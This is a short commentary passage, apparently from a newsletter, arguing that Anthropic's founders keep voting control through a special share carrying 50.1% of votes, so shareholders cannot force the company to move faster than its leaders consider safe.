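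In June SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicted that shareholders would punish Anthropic whenever caution let OpenAI get ahead. Anthropic's founders have protected themselves against this better than most, by jointly holding a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many other shares the company issues. Investors can sell and drive the price down, but they cannot outvote the founders, so Amodei will not be able to say that shareholders forced him to go faster than he says is safe.
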